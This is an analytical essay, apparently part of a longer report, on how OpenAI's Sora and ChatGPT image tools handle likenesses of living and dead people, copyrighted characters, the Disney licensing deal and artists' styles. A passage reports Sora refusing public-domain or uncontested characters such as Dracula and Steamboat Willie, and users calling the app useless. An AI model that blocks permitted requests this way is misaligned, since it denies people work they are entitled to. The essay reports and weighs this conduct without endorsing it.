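Suppose a professional impersonator of a living singer records a cameo in full costume. The cameo rules would allow the video because the face is his own and he has agreed to its use. But OpenAI's usage policies also banned misleading people through impersonation, so a comedy sketch would probably be fine and a fake advertisement would not. The two videos may look the same, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual" and not easy for classifiers to detect.

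A woman who happens to look like Scarlett Johansson has as much right to use her own face as Johansson does. If the app blocks every face that resembles Johansson's, this woman can't use her own cameo. If it accepts her cameo and she opens it to everyone, strangers can make videos that most viewers will take to be of Johansson. The app could at least trace that face to a real woman who had agreed, which it can't do when a user gets a similar face by describing Johansson's features. TechRadar found the position on lookalikes hazy, and OpenAI published no standard for how close a resemblance had to be before Sora blocked it. Families may mind a poor copy as much as a good one. Zelda Williams complained partly that people settled for something that "vaguely looks and sounds like" her father.

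In its safety post of March 2026, OpenAI said that likeness includes a person's voice, so even a clip of a cat speaking in Cranston's voice should have needed his permission. It is unclear how Sora would have detected such a clip. Its safety systems scanned transcripts, which recorded the words but not the sound of the voice, so a transcript of the cat talking about the weather would not have pointed to Cranston. OpenAI may have had other checks on voices that it did not describe.

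OpenAI said that Sora blocked attempts to make music imitating "living artists or existing works". That would have ruled out a new song in the style of a living singer, but Sora apparently allowed one in the voice of Whitney Houston, who died in 2012, unless her estate had asked OpenAI to keep her out of the app.

Many dead people have no estate that could opt them out. This hardly matters for Julius Caesar, but it does for someone who died in 1990 and whose children have never hired a lawyer or heard of Sora. The website No Film School found it unclear how OpenAI would protect public figures without representatives. As the October statements were worded, nobody could make a valid request for such people, so Sora would have allowed their likenesses by default indefinitely.

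The rules were an even worse fit for dead people who had not been public figures. If Ben wanted to animate a photo of his late grandfather, he could not honestly make the attestation Sora required for photos unless his grandfather had agreed before he died. OpenAI's post on photo uploads did not mention dead relatives.

The last difficulty is deciding who speaks for the family. Bernice King, Martin Luther King's daughter, publicly objected to the videos, but according to the joint statement, OpenAI acted at the request of King, Inc. A son or daughter who does not represent the estate may have had no right to make a request. If two siblings share the rights, one may want to license their father's likeness while the other wants it blocked. OpenAI published no rule for such disagreements. The simplest rule would be to treat the siblings like two owners in the formula, so that either could block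 the likeness by refusing. That would protect the sibling who objects, but it would also let one estranged relative block a film that the rest of the family supports.

### Free speech and family control

OpenAI's statements refer to free speech without explaining the argument. It is probably that if every depiction of a dead person needed the family's permission, descendants could suppress criticism and satire along with the abuse. Writers and film-makers have long depicted the dead, often in ways the families of the dead hated. Hürriyet Daily News lists Saddam Hussein among the people in Sora videos, and few would want his heirs to decide whether anyone may mock him.

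The US Constitution did not require OpenAI to take this view, because the First Amendment restricts how the government can regulate speech and does not oblige a private company to make a video. OpenAI could have blocked videos of all dead people, as the system card seemed to promise, but made a product choice not to.

Bernice King rejected the argument as applied to her father. Many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech", she wrote, and were "foolishness". She added that he had never held elected office and his image was not in the public domain. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, she also pointed out that many states let an estate control the commercial use of a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years.

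Foolishness is a poor test, because a lot of good satire is foolish. Her objection is stronger if it is about these particular clips. A video of King robbing a grocery store has nothing to do with his life or ideas and repeats a racist stereotype. It also looks like real footage, unlike a cartoon or a stage play. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told Hürriyet Daily News that suddenly receiving videos of a dead family member would be "traumatizing".

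OpenAI should have blocked some of these clips without waiting for the estate to object. It tested Sora's filters for hateful content before launch, and a filter that assessed the whole scene could have blocked clips of King making monkey noises. Such a filter could also have allowed a history teacher to show King giving a speech that nobody had filmed, a use that the pause on all videos of King blocked.

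Zelda Williams did not want strangers making any videos of her father, even harmless ones, so a content filter would not have helped her. Here the two positions conflict. OpenAI's compromise, which Axios called "ask forgiveness, not permission", was to allow the videos by default and let an estate stop them. This favored free speech for figures like Caesar, whom no estate represents. But it fits badly with OpenAI's own statement that families should ultimately have control, because a family first had to discover the videos and then find out whom to ask.

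Blocking depictions of the recently dead until an estate agreed, with exceptions for satire, teaching and news, would have been a better compromise. OpenAI would then have had to define "recently" as a fixed number of years, which it never did, and find a way to recognise satire, which is difficult for software and often for people. The rule would also have covered only OpenAI. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that other platforms might not impose the same limits, so Kelly Carlin-McCall could have had her father removed from Sora and still received an email about a video from another platform.

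## Why did Sora move from opt-out to opt-in for copyrighted characters?

At launch, Sora let users put cartoon characters in videos unless somebody objected, much as it did with dead celebrities. But the characters' owners included some of the largest media companies in the world, and OpenAI announced a change after three days.

### The launch rule

On 29 September 2025, a day before the app's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora would use copyrighted material unless the owners asked OpenAI to leave it out. OpenAI had started telling studios and talent agencies about the rule over the previous week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Studios therefore had about a week to decide, while illustrators and small publishers may have heard of the rule only from the news.

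On launch day, OpenAI officials described the opt-out rule as a continuation of the company's policy for generated images, Seetharaman and Chmielewski reported for Reuters. People familiar with the matter told them that Disney had already opted out.

Other owners could opt out too, but OpenAI said that an artist or studio could not have a blanket opt-out, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI Promises More 'Granular Control' to Copyright Owners*. The company referred owners to a "copyright disputes form". Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, said it would block characters when their owners asked and respond to takedown requests. Blocking a character stopped new videos of it, but owners had to find each existing video before they could request its takedown.

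Rightsholders had to opt out each character separately, so those with large catalogues had the most work. A publisher with 40 series and five main characters in each would have had to make 200 requests. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* called this an onerous task that "no company is equipped to do". OpenAI does not seem to have explained why it didn't accept blanket opt-outs, but there is a plausible technical reason. A filter can't block "everything we own" until someone turns that phrase into names and pictures, and OpenAI left that job to the owners.

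Seetharaman and Chmielewski heard that Disney had opted out of having its material appear in the app. It is unclear how, since this sounds like the blanket refusal that OpenAI said it did not accept. Disney may have sent a long list of characters, or it may have got better terms because of its size. OpenAI had been talking to various copyright holders for weeks, so Disney probably didn't need the form.

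### From launch to Altman's post

OpenAI released the app on Tuesday 30 September. Press accounts of the next two days don't date particular videos, but they agree on what users were making. The Guardian looked through the feed that week and found characters from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *South Park*, *Pokémon* and *Rick and Morty*. None of these belongs to Disney, which is consistent with its opt-out having worked. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* also cited Disney's case as evidence that OpenAI was honouring such requests.

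Sora users put SpongeBob in fake police bodycam footage of a traffic stop, where he swore and sped away, according to TheWrap. NPR described a video of him cooking illegal drugs, The Spokesman-Review described one of him speaking from behind the desk in the Oval Office, and Creative Bloq described a Nazi version. Other users joked about the copyright rule. *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls* mentions videos in which Pikachu and SpongeBob meet an AI-generated Altman and criticise OpenAI's approach to copyright.

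Talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. In CNBC's *Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that many users' videos of cartoon characters would infringe copyright, and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot" of lawsuits. In Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI’s Copyright Gamble* (2025), the law firm's copyright partner Jason Bloom calls the opt-out arrangement unusual because people typically have to get explicit permission first.

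Altman published his post on Friday 3 October. The Guardian dates it to Saturday, probably because it was already past midnight in London.

### What Altman promised

Altman announced two changes, neither of them strictly an opt-in rule. First, he promised rightsholders "more granular control over generation of characters", which he compared with the opt-in model for faces. Owners wanted to specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all", and Altman said OpenAI would let them decide and apply the same standard to everyone. Second, he planned to share some of Sora's revenue with owners who welcomed videos of their characters.

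Altman did not say what Sora would do about a character whose owner never answered, the only case in which opt-in and opt-out differ. Journalists interpreted his statement in opposite ways. *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls* took the word "opt-in" to suggest that Sora would block characters until their owners agreed. eWeek said in its headline that OpenAI would let copyright holders opt out. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) reported that owners would be able to block their characters, which is true under either rule.

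About a week after launch, Sora was refusing to generate even Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula. Creative Bloq reported that some users were furious and called the app practically useless because it kept warning them that their requests broke the new guardrails.

The Dracula refusal suggests an opt-in system, because an opt-out system should block only the characters that somebody has asked it to block, and nobody owns Dracula. The refusals of Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh are weaker evidence. Disney had opted out, so a filter meant for its newer versions of Mickey and Pooh could have caught the old ones by mistake.

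OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the default changed or published a list of the characters users could use. The evidence for a move to opt-in is therefore Altman's comparison with faces and the refusals users received.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

Altman said OpenAI made the change because it had listened to users and rightsholders. He said many owners were "very excited" about what he called "interactive fan fiction" and wanted to set their own terms. That may be true of some owners, but he did not mention the threat of lawsuits, which OpenAI must also have considered.

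OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change. Altman wrote that people were making far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for very small audiences, and that it would "have to somehow make money". He hoped that owners would value the attention their characters got even more than a share of the revenue. But a studio has little to sell if users can already use its characters for free, so if OpenAI wanted studios as business partners, it had to let them withhold their characters.

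Creative Bloq presents the reversal as a response to complaints from media companies and bodies such as the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group of the major Hollywood studios. Studios may well have complained in private, but *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) came out on 6 October, three days after Altman's post, so it cannot have prompted the post. It may have sped up the blocking that users noticed that week.

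OpenAI probably expected the objections, since Altman wrote that the company had spent a lot of time discussing the question before launch. Sora became the top free app in Apple's App Store within a week, according to TheWrap, and users could still make videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu during its climb. OpenAI got publicity from the opt-out rule before dropping it, though there is no evidence that it planned this.

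### Outputs and training data

MPA chairman Charles Rivkin said in the group's statement that videos infringing its members' films, shows and characters had "proliferated" on Sora and social media. He noted that OpenAI had promised more control only "soon", and said that OpenAI, not rightsholders, was responsible for preventing infringement.

Rivkin is asking for more than an opt-in rule. Suppose Sora blocks Pikachu by default but still generates him when a user describes him without using his name. OpenAI could say that its policy was sound and invite Pikachu's owner to report the video. On Rivkin's view, OpenAI should have stopped the video without relying on the owner to report it.

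The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which fights piracy of Japanese films, anime and games, sent OpenAI a written request on 27 October. Its members include Studio Ghibli, Bandai Namco and Square Enix, according to PocketGamer.biz. In its English announcement, CODA said that "a large portion" of what Sora produced closely resembled Japanese content. The Japanese version, *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (CODA, 2025), says only that Sora had generated a large number of such videos. The Japanese wording is easier to believe, since CODA would have struggled to measure the proportion from outside OpenAI.

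More than three weeks after Altman's post, CODA, relying on media reports, still described Sora's system as opt-out and objected to it on legal grounds. It said that using a copyrighted work in Japan in principle requires permission beforehand, and that Japan has no system that lets a company avoid liability by accepting objections afterwards. "In principle" allows for exceptions, which CODA did not discuss.

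CODA asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' content without their permission, and to respond sincerely when members complained about Sora's videos. The second request, like Rivkin's demand, concerned only the videos, and OpenAI could address it by adding filters and staff. But a model that has learned to draw Pikachu can still draw him when a filter hides the result. To meet the first request, OpenAI would probably have had to train the model again without members' films if it had already used them.

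Leaving the films out of the training data would not have kept copyrighted characters out of Sora's videos, because the model could have learned what Pikachu looks like from fans' drawings and photos of toys. Owners would also have found it hard to check whether OpenAI had left the films out, since nobody outside the company could look through the training data. They could check what Sora's videos showed by typing in prompts, as anyone could.

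CODA argued that when a system reproduces specific works, the copying during training may infringe copyright. Altman's post promised owners control over "generation" but did not mention training. Owners could therefore keep a character out of Sora's videos, but the post gave them no say over the material used to train the next model.

The talks continued until OpenAI told CODA on 27 March 2026 that it was ending Sora. CODA says in *OpenAI 社から「Sora2」サービス終了に関する報告を受領* (2026) that it had kept OpenAI informed of infringements during the talks, and warns that other companies have started similar services. It does not say that OpenAI ever agreed to stop training on CODA members' work.

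### Why a character is harder to protect than a face

When someone records a cameo, which includes reading three numbers aloud, OpenAI gets a picture of their face, evidence that they are the person in it, and an account where they can change their settings. A fictional character such as Pikachu can't go through this process, so someone has to claim the right to control how the character is used. OpenAI then has to decide whether to believe the claim, which may mean reading contracts.

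Often a character has more than one rightsholder. Nintendo, Creatures and Game Freak share the rights to Pokémon. Spider-Man belongs to Marvel, which Disney owns, but Sony has the right to make films about him. It isn't obvious whether a fan's ten-second video is more like a film or a comic, and a contract written before such apps existed may not specify which. OpenAI could have required permission from everyone with a plausible claim, but then one company could have blocked a character that another wanted to license.

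The app also has to recognise the character, even when a user asks only for a chubby yellow mouse with red cheeks and a tail like a lightning bolt. The output monitor may catch the finished video, but a character's appearance can vary much more than a person's face. Ben's features keep roughly the same proportions across photos, while Pikachu can be crocheted from wool or covered in realistic fur and people will still recognise it.

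Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compares Sora with early YouTube, which was full of infringing videos until a lawsuit pushed it to fingerprint every upload. Fingerprinting finds copies of recordings already in the system's database. It would not have caught a Sora video of SpongeBob in a traffic stop, because the video didn't copy an existing episode. Sora had to recognise the character himself in new scenes.

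OpenAI could have made its filters stricter, but they would then have blocked more innocent users. Suppose a girl invents a round yellow hamster with pointed ears for a story. Sora may refuse to generate it because it looks too much like Pikachu. A woman who resembles Scarlett Johansson can record her own face to show that it is hers. The girl could upload her drawing, but that would not show whether she had invented the hamster or copied it.

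Even when a filter correctly identifies a character, that may not settle whether the user needs permission. Anyone in the United States can use the 1928 Mickey Mouse, but not some later versions, so a filter has to distinguish between them. Parody is even harder to filter. Suppose a user makes a video of Pikachu organising a strike because he is tired of fighting for his trainer's benefit. Many countries allow some parodies without the owner's permission, but the filter would match Pikachu just as it would in any other video. An opt-in rule suits parody especially badly because the user has to ask permission from the company the joke is about.

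### What Disney agreed to

Disney announced on 11 December 2025 that it would license its characters to Sora for three years, about ten weeks after news broke that it had opted out. According to The Walt Disney Company, the agreement covered more than 200 "animated, masked and creature characters" from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, along with costumes, props, vehicles and settings. Starting in early 2026, users would be able to use them in short Sora videos and in pictures made with ChatGPT Images.

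The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices, which explains the phrase about masks and creatures. Darth Vader wears a mask and Groot is a tree, so neither needs an actor's face. Actors played Han Solo and Luke Skywalker without masks, so they were to appear only in animated or illustrated versions. Videomaker's *Landmark agreement means Disney characters are coming to OpenAI Sora* gives the example of Wolverine, who would appear as a generic comic-book figure without the film actor's looks or voice.

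This let Disney license its characters without also needing the actors' permission. The separation was imperfect, because a good drawing of Han Solo may well look like Harrison Ford. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it would "closely monitor" the deal, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025).

Actors provide the voices of cartoon characters. Disney's contract with OpenAI would not have let users include the voices associated with any of its characters or make long videos, Axios' *Walt Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for Sora* (2025) reported. The contract also had what Axios called a "voluminous brand appendix" listing situations in which Disney did not want its characters to appear. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, citing the New York Times, says the forbidden subjects included sex, drugs, alcohol and meetings with other companies' characters.

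Disney's answer therefore depended on the scene as well as the character. The table shows how the reported terms would apply to some requests Ana might have made for Ben's birthday.

| Ana's request | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simba dances with Ben | Yes, if Ben's cameo settings allow it | Simba was on the list |
| Simba sings in his voice from the film | No | No character voices |
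| An illustrated Luke Skywalker cuts the cake | Yes | The list included illustrated versions |
| Luke Skywalker cuts the cake with Mark Hamill's face | No | No actors' faces |
| Stitch gets drunk | No | No alcohol |
| Simba dances with Pikachu | No | No meetings with other companies' characters |

Ana could not have put Simba and Pikachu in the same video even if Pikachu's owner had also given Sora permission, because Disney's permission did not cover combining the two characters.

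Disney would also have kept some control after users made their videos. A joint committee with OpenAI was to watch for videos that broke the rules in the brand appendix. A source told Axios that Disney would have some ownership rights over videos with its characters, and it could show the best ones on Disney+. Ben could delete a video of himself, but OpenAI offered him no ownership rights over it.

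Altman had promised the same standard for everyone, but OpenAI was unlikely to set up a joint committee with the author of one picture book, who would have had to use whatever settings the app offered. Disney could bargain because OpenAI wanted its characters and Disney had refused to allow their use. The change of default in October can't explain Disney's terms, because Disney had already opted out and its characters should have been unavailable both before and after Altman's post.

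In their announcement, the two companies promised to respect owners' rights "in relation to the outputs of models". They did not mention training.

### Who got paid

The only payment the companies announced was a $1 billion investment that Disney was to make in OpenAI. Disney was also to receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* says OpenAI would also compensate Disney for the use of its characters at an undisclosed rate. Bloomberg reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee, so the warrants may have been the compensation. Malik (2025), in *Disney’s OpenAI deal is exclusive for just one year*, reported that Disney had given OpenAI only one year of exclusivity, after which it could sign similar deals with other AI companies.

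None of this took effect. The companies announced the deal before negotiating the final contracts, and OpenAI dropped Sora before the deal closed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026), teams from both companies were working on a Sora project on the evening of 23 March 2026, and the Disney team learned 30 minutes after that meeting that OpenAI was dropping the tool. One person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull". People familiar with the matter separately told Reuters that no money had changed hands. According to Flook's *Disney's $1B AI Deal Goes Bust as OpenAI Announces Sora Shutdown*, Disney publicly said it respected the decision and would keep looking for AI platforms that respect creators' rights.

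OpenAI abandoned Sora before rolling out the characters, according to the law firm Bird Marella (2026). The firm suggests that the delay may be instructive, because the companies first had to build guardrails for training data, outputs and brand protection.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a payment to any rightsholder before the app closed, although Altman had said in October that it planned to start sharing revenue "very soon". When OpenAI announced the Disney deal in December, it called Disney the first major content licensing partner on Sora, so it had presumably not been paying any other big studio for its characters. Disney never received any money. A smaller owner may have had a private arrangement.

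## How do OpenAI's image tools treat public figures and artists?

ChatGPT could generate images long before OpenAI launched the Sora app, and it still can now that the app is gone. In 2023, OpenAI tried to block it from depicting any public figure. In March 2025, the company began to allow images of any adult public figure who hadn't objected. Six months later, it chose the opposite rule for living celebrities in Sora.

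### DALL·E 3 and the missing names

OpenAI worried that pictures of public figures would spread misinformation and show people without their consent. When it tested an early version of DALL·E 3 with more than 100,000 requests, it found public figures in about 3,500 of the resulting images.

The released version could refuse a request or, as with LeBron James, replace the name with a description. Replacing the name is less strict, but the description can still identify the person. In a request for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a well-respected elderly black politician". An image model trained on thousands of photos of Mandela may well draw him anyway, so OpenAI also needed the check on finished pictures.

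OpenAI described no way for a public figure to lift the ban. A candidate who wanted supporters to make posters of her could not have given them permission, and a history teacher who asked for a picture of Mandela got one of an anonymous old man. In the formula, P was 0 for every public figure. OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to thehuman2ai, more than a year after adopting a looser rule for its newer image generator.

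### The March 2025 opt-out

OpenAI built the new generator into GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The generator could often depict a public figure from a written prompt alone, and OpenAI chose not to block this for adult public figures. It applied the same content rules as for uploaded photos of people, which barred erotic and hateful images, among others. It also tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, but the wording of that rule left unclear whether cartoons of them were allowed.

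OpenAI gave education, history, satire and political speech as reasons for the change. The history teacher could now have her picture of Mandela.

Public figures who didn't want to appear could tell OpenAI through an online form, linked from its policy page *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (22 July 2025). The page offers the form to "public figures", but Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, had written in her post on Reservoir Samples that the opt-out list was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models".

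The model can't draw Ben from his name because it hasn't learned what he looks like. If "can be depicted" refers to written prompts, he doesn't qualify for the opt-out and doesn't need it. If it includes uploaded photos, everyone qualifies. A reader asked under Jang's post what she thought about opt-outs for "normal" figures, which suggests that her wording hadn't settled this. Neither Jang nor the policy page mentions agents or estates, so it is also unclear who could have opted out on behalf of a dead celebrity.

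The form's effect on uploaded photos is just as uncertain. The policy page introduces the form right after a statement that the generator can depict public figures from a text prompt. A separate rule on the same page bars users from editing an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Photos are therefore opt-in, while names in prompts are opt-out. For example, Ana needs the prime minister's explicit consent to add a party hat to a news photo of him, but she needs nobody's consent to type his name and ask for a party hat, even though the two pictures may look the same.

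OpenAI did not describe any check that the person in a photo had agreed to the edit. Its software mainly checked for children. At launch, the generator refused to edit photorealistic pictures of children, and a classifier labeled each upload as showing no photorealistic person, an adult or a child. OpenAI tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, so the generator could also refuse to edit a photo of a young-looking adult who had agreed.

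OpenAI has never said whether an actor's opt-out applies when a user uploads a film still of him. Blocking the actor's name wouldn't help if the user only typed "make this man bald". The system would have to recognise his face by comparing it with a reference picture, and it would have to run the same comparison on everyone else's uploads, including family photos. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to do this, but people considering the opt-out form needed to know whether it covered uploads.

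OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how many people are on the opt-out list or how quickly it acts on requests. Without knowing how many people are on the list, outsiders can't tell whether the opt-out is a working control or has hardly been used. The company also hasn't publicly explained how it confirms the identity of the person filing. Someone could try to stop satire of a politician by filing in his name. Sora uses a live recording to address this problem, but the opt-out process OpenAI has described doesn't include one.

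### Jang's argument

Jang published her post in the week of the launch. Her case for an opt-out list depends on some general views about refusing requests as well as on what she wrote about public figures. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what people may create. Users always come up with good uses that the employees had not imagined.
2. Small benefits, such as a joke between friends, have real value. They shouldn't have to justify themselves against the worst thing that might happen.
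3. Refusing requests also does harm, but it is easy to overlook because nobody sees the pictures and ideas that never came about.
4. Public figures are a difficult case because news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can conflict.
5. The same policy should apply to everyone regardless of status, and OpenAI shouldn't judge who is "important enough" to protect.
6. People whom the models can depict should therefore decide for themselves, by joining an opt-out list.

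The argument against ranking people by importance is sound. DALL·E 3 relied on a list of public figures that OpenAI wrote, so someone at the company had to decide whether a regional politician or a minor YouTuber belonged on it.

But that argument supports opt-in equally well. If OpenAI had blocked everyone until they agreed, it still would not have had to rank anybody, and people would still have decided for themselves. Jang's reason for choosing opt-out must therefore rest on her points about creativity and the hidden downsides of refusals. Those points are persuasive for public figures, since few presidents would agree to let strangers mock them.

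However, an opt-out rule protects satire only until its target opts out. If a prime minister who hates cartoons of himself does so, the people he governs lose a way to make fun of him. Jang didn't want OpenAI's staff to decide what users could create, but the opt-out list leaves the decision about satire to its target, who has the strongest motive to refuse.

A narrower opt-out would have suited Jang's argument better. OpenAI could have let politicians block photorealistic pictures of themselves while still allowing obvious cartoons. It could have let private citizens who became known against their will, such as crime victims, block all pictures of themselves. OpenAI would then have had to treat people differently according to their role in public life, which Jang wanted to avoid. That still seems worth doing, since a head of state and a crime victim don't have the same claim to be left alone.

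### Finding out too late

An opt-out is of little use to people who don't know about it. BGR's *ChatGPT Celebrity Deepfakes Are Going Viral* complained that opting out was the only way for celebrities to stop deepfakes of themselves, which were already easy to make. It also asked why OpenAI had left the explanation to an employee's Substack instead of the company blog.

BGR adds that OpenAI had not addressed these safety matters in its original announcement. The company had disclosed the opt-out in an addendum to GPT-4o's system card, dated 25 March, the day of the launch. But hardly any actors or members of parliament read such addenda, and this one covered the opt-out in a single sentence within a subsection.

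Two weeks later, UTS (2025), an Australian university, wrote in a short commentary that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know that they could. People outside OpenAI couldn't tell which, and neither could OpenAI if it knew only that they hadn't submitted an opt-out form.

The tool probably spread much faster than news of the opt-out form. UTS cites a claim that ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour after the release. Someone who opted out the next day could at best prevent new pictures.

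OpenAI could have met much of this objection by opening the form a month before releasing the generator and writing to parliaments, actors' unions and sports leagues. It later gave studios about a week's warning before Sora, which was short but better than nothing. Jang's post did not discuss advance notice. A month's delay would also have kept users from making harmless pictures, as she might have replied, but that is a small loss compared with a convincing fake that can never be withdrawn.

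The objection is weaker for the most famous people. A president has staff who follow the news, and newspaper cartoonists have never needed his permission to draw him. The objection is strongest for people the model can depict who have no publicist, such as a local councillor or a retired athlete. They are also the least likely to hear about the form from a journalist or a lawyer.

### Living artists and studio styles

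OpenAI was more cautious about artists. The DALL·E 3 system refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. To show the effect of an artist's name, OpenAI used two otherwise identical prompts for a colourful, abstract cat, one of which called the cat "Picasso-inspired". Picasso died in 1973, so the refusal did not cover him.

In March 2025, OpenAI continued to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, calling this a conservative approach while it learned how artists were using the new generator. Users could depict a living painter who hadn't objected, but they couldn't request a picture in that painter's style, even if the painter would have welcomed it.

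Many users asked instead for the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *My Neighbour Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. They turned photos into Ghibli-style scenes and made a Ghibli-style *Lord of the Rings* trailer that went viral, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told The Verge, in a report reposted by techyes, that the company blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles". She praised the "delightful and inspired original fan creations" that people had made with those studio styles.

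There is a reasonable case for treating an individual artist's style differently from a studio's. An illustrator's style may be her livelihood, and a client who can type her name into ChatGPT may no longer pay her. A studio's style is the work of many people, and the studio earns its money from films and merchandise, so a fan who makes a Ghibli-style portrait of his dog is not replacing a Ghibli film.

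The distinction between an artist's style and a studio's is hard to apply to Ghibli, because people associate its look mainly with one man, its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was 84 when OpenAI released the generator. Under OpenAI's rule, a user couldn't ask for a picture in Miyazaki's style but could name his studio and get something very similar. The distinction is even harder to draw for smaller studios. If an illustrator works alone and calls her business a studio, either half of the rule could apply to her, and OpenAI published no definition that would settle which one does.

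OpenAI described no way for living artists to lift the refusal to imitate their style, or for Ghibli to stop imitations of its own. The opt-out form was for people who objected to pictures of themselves, so Miyazaki could have used it to block images of his face but not imitations of his studio's style. Copyright gave Ghibli little help either, because it generally protects particular works and characters rather than a way of drawing.

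ChatGPT did not apply the rule consistently. According to The Decoder, it sometimes refused Ghibli requests on copyright grounds even though OpenAI allowed studio styles. Jang's post did not mention copyright, so it didn't help users understand these refusals. Perhaps the software failed to distinguish the studio's style from its characters, which, unlike the style, have an owner.

OpenAI allowed the Ghibli style in the viral pictures, but its policy page required users to have the explicit consent of anyone else in the photos they edited. Many users probably never asked. Most of the people pictured were presumably pleased, or at least didn't mind, which may be why the argument was almost entirely about Ghibli.

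### What the rule is now

OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 on 4 November. It no longer mentions the opt-out or the refusal to imitate living artists' styles in the safety documents for these models, including the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* and the short safety passage in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

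| Subject | March 2025 card | Images 2.0 card | Images 2.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Allowed unless they opt out | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Living artists' styles | Refused | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deepfakes of real people | Extra safeguards against sexual ones | Political, sexual and other sensitive ones banned | Same ban |
| Uploaded photos | Content checks, no edits to photos of children | Content checks | Content checks, with photo and prompt also assessed together |

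Most likely, the old rule still applies and OpenAI saw no need to repeat it. OpenAI describes each model's safeguards as building on the previous model's, and the PDF of its Images 2.0 card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, links back to the March 2025 card. But the policy page with the form names only the GPT-4o generator, and OpenAI has not confirmed in these documents that opting out of that generator also covers its successors. An actor who filled in the form in 2025 would have to type her own name into ChatGPT to find out, and a single refusal would be weak evidence that her opt-out still applied.

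The ban on sensitive deepfakes probably still allows harmless pictures of celebrities. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited using someone's likeness without consent only when the use could have certain effects. A picture of a singer eating ice cream is unlikely to break that rule. A photorealistic picture of a president asleep at a summit is harder to classify, because it could be satire or a political deepfake.

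OpenAI seems to have become warier of satire. In March 2025, it gave satire as a reason to allow images of public figures. The Images 2.5 card lists religious satire among the things OpenAI's safeguards should protect against, along with "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". This note only describes a category of test prompts, so it may not reflect the full policy, but it is hard to reconcile with Jang's enthusiasm for creative freedom.

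Photos have also become more important. OpenAI advertised that Images 2.5 was better at keeping people recognisable when users put them in new settings or styles. OpenAI also let users share prompts for others to try with their own photos. For someone like Ben, whose likeness the model can't produce from his name alone, more accurate likenesses from photos are a bigger change than anything OpenAI did about celebrities.

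Checking the photo and prompt together is a sensible response. A photo of a woman at a party is harmless, and "add bruises to the face" could be a request about film make-up, but together they could produce false evidence of an assault. However, the check screens for malicious edits and can't establish whether the woman agreed to a harmless one.

### GIFs and saved photos

Images 2.6 added animation, which the model produces by drawing a series of still frames on one sheet and playing them in a loop, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Ticong reports in *ChatGPT Can Now Turn Photos Into Animated GIFs With Images 2.6* that users can start from a written prompt or an uploaded photo and describe which parts should move, so Ana could upload a photo of Ben standing still and make him dance.

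OpenAI has apparently stated no safeguards specifically for GIFs of real people. The launch posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) include none, and neither Mediasat nor Ticong reports any. None of these sources mentions the opt-out either. The general ban on sensitive deepfakes presumably applies to GIFs, and the existing output monitor could check every frame, since each is a still picture.

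Checking a GIF's frames one by one might not be enough. Two politicians who seem to be sharing a secret in one frame may kiss when the frames play in order, and what looks like a friendly hand near someone's cheek may turn out to be a slap. OpenAI had cited motion as one reason for being stricter with Sora than with its image tools. A short, silent GIF is less persuasive than a Sora video with a cloned voice, but it also shows motion, which weakens that reason for having different rules.

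The same release lets users save a reference image under a name and use it in later conversations by typing @ and that name. In April, Android Authority (2026) had found signs of an upcoming feature that would let users store a photo of themselves and replace or delete it. For the released version, Ticong gives the example of saving a pet or a character. None of the reports mentions a rule limiting users to their own faces or a check that other people have agreed to the use of theirs.

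In Sora, Ana could use Ben's cameo only as his settings allowed, and he could see what she made. In ChatGPT, "@Ben" could be a photo she had saved, and OpenAI has announced no way for Ben to find or delete it.

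## How do Google's image and video tools treat real people and characters?

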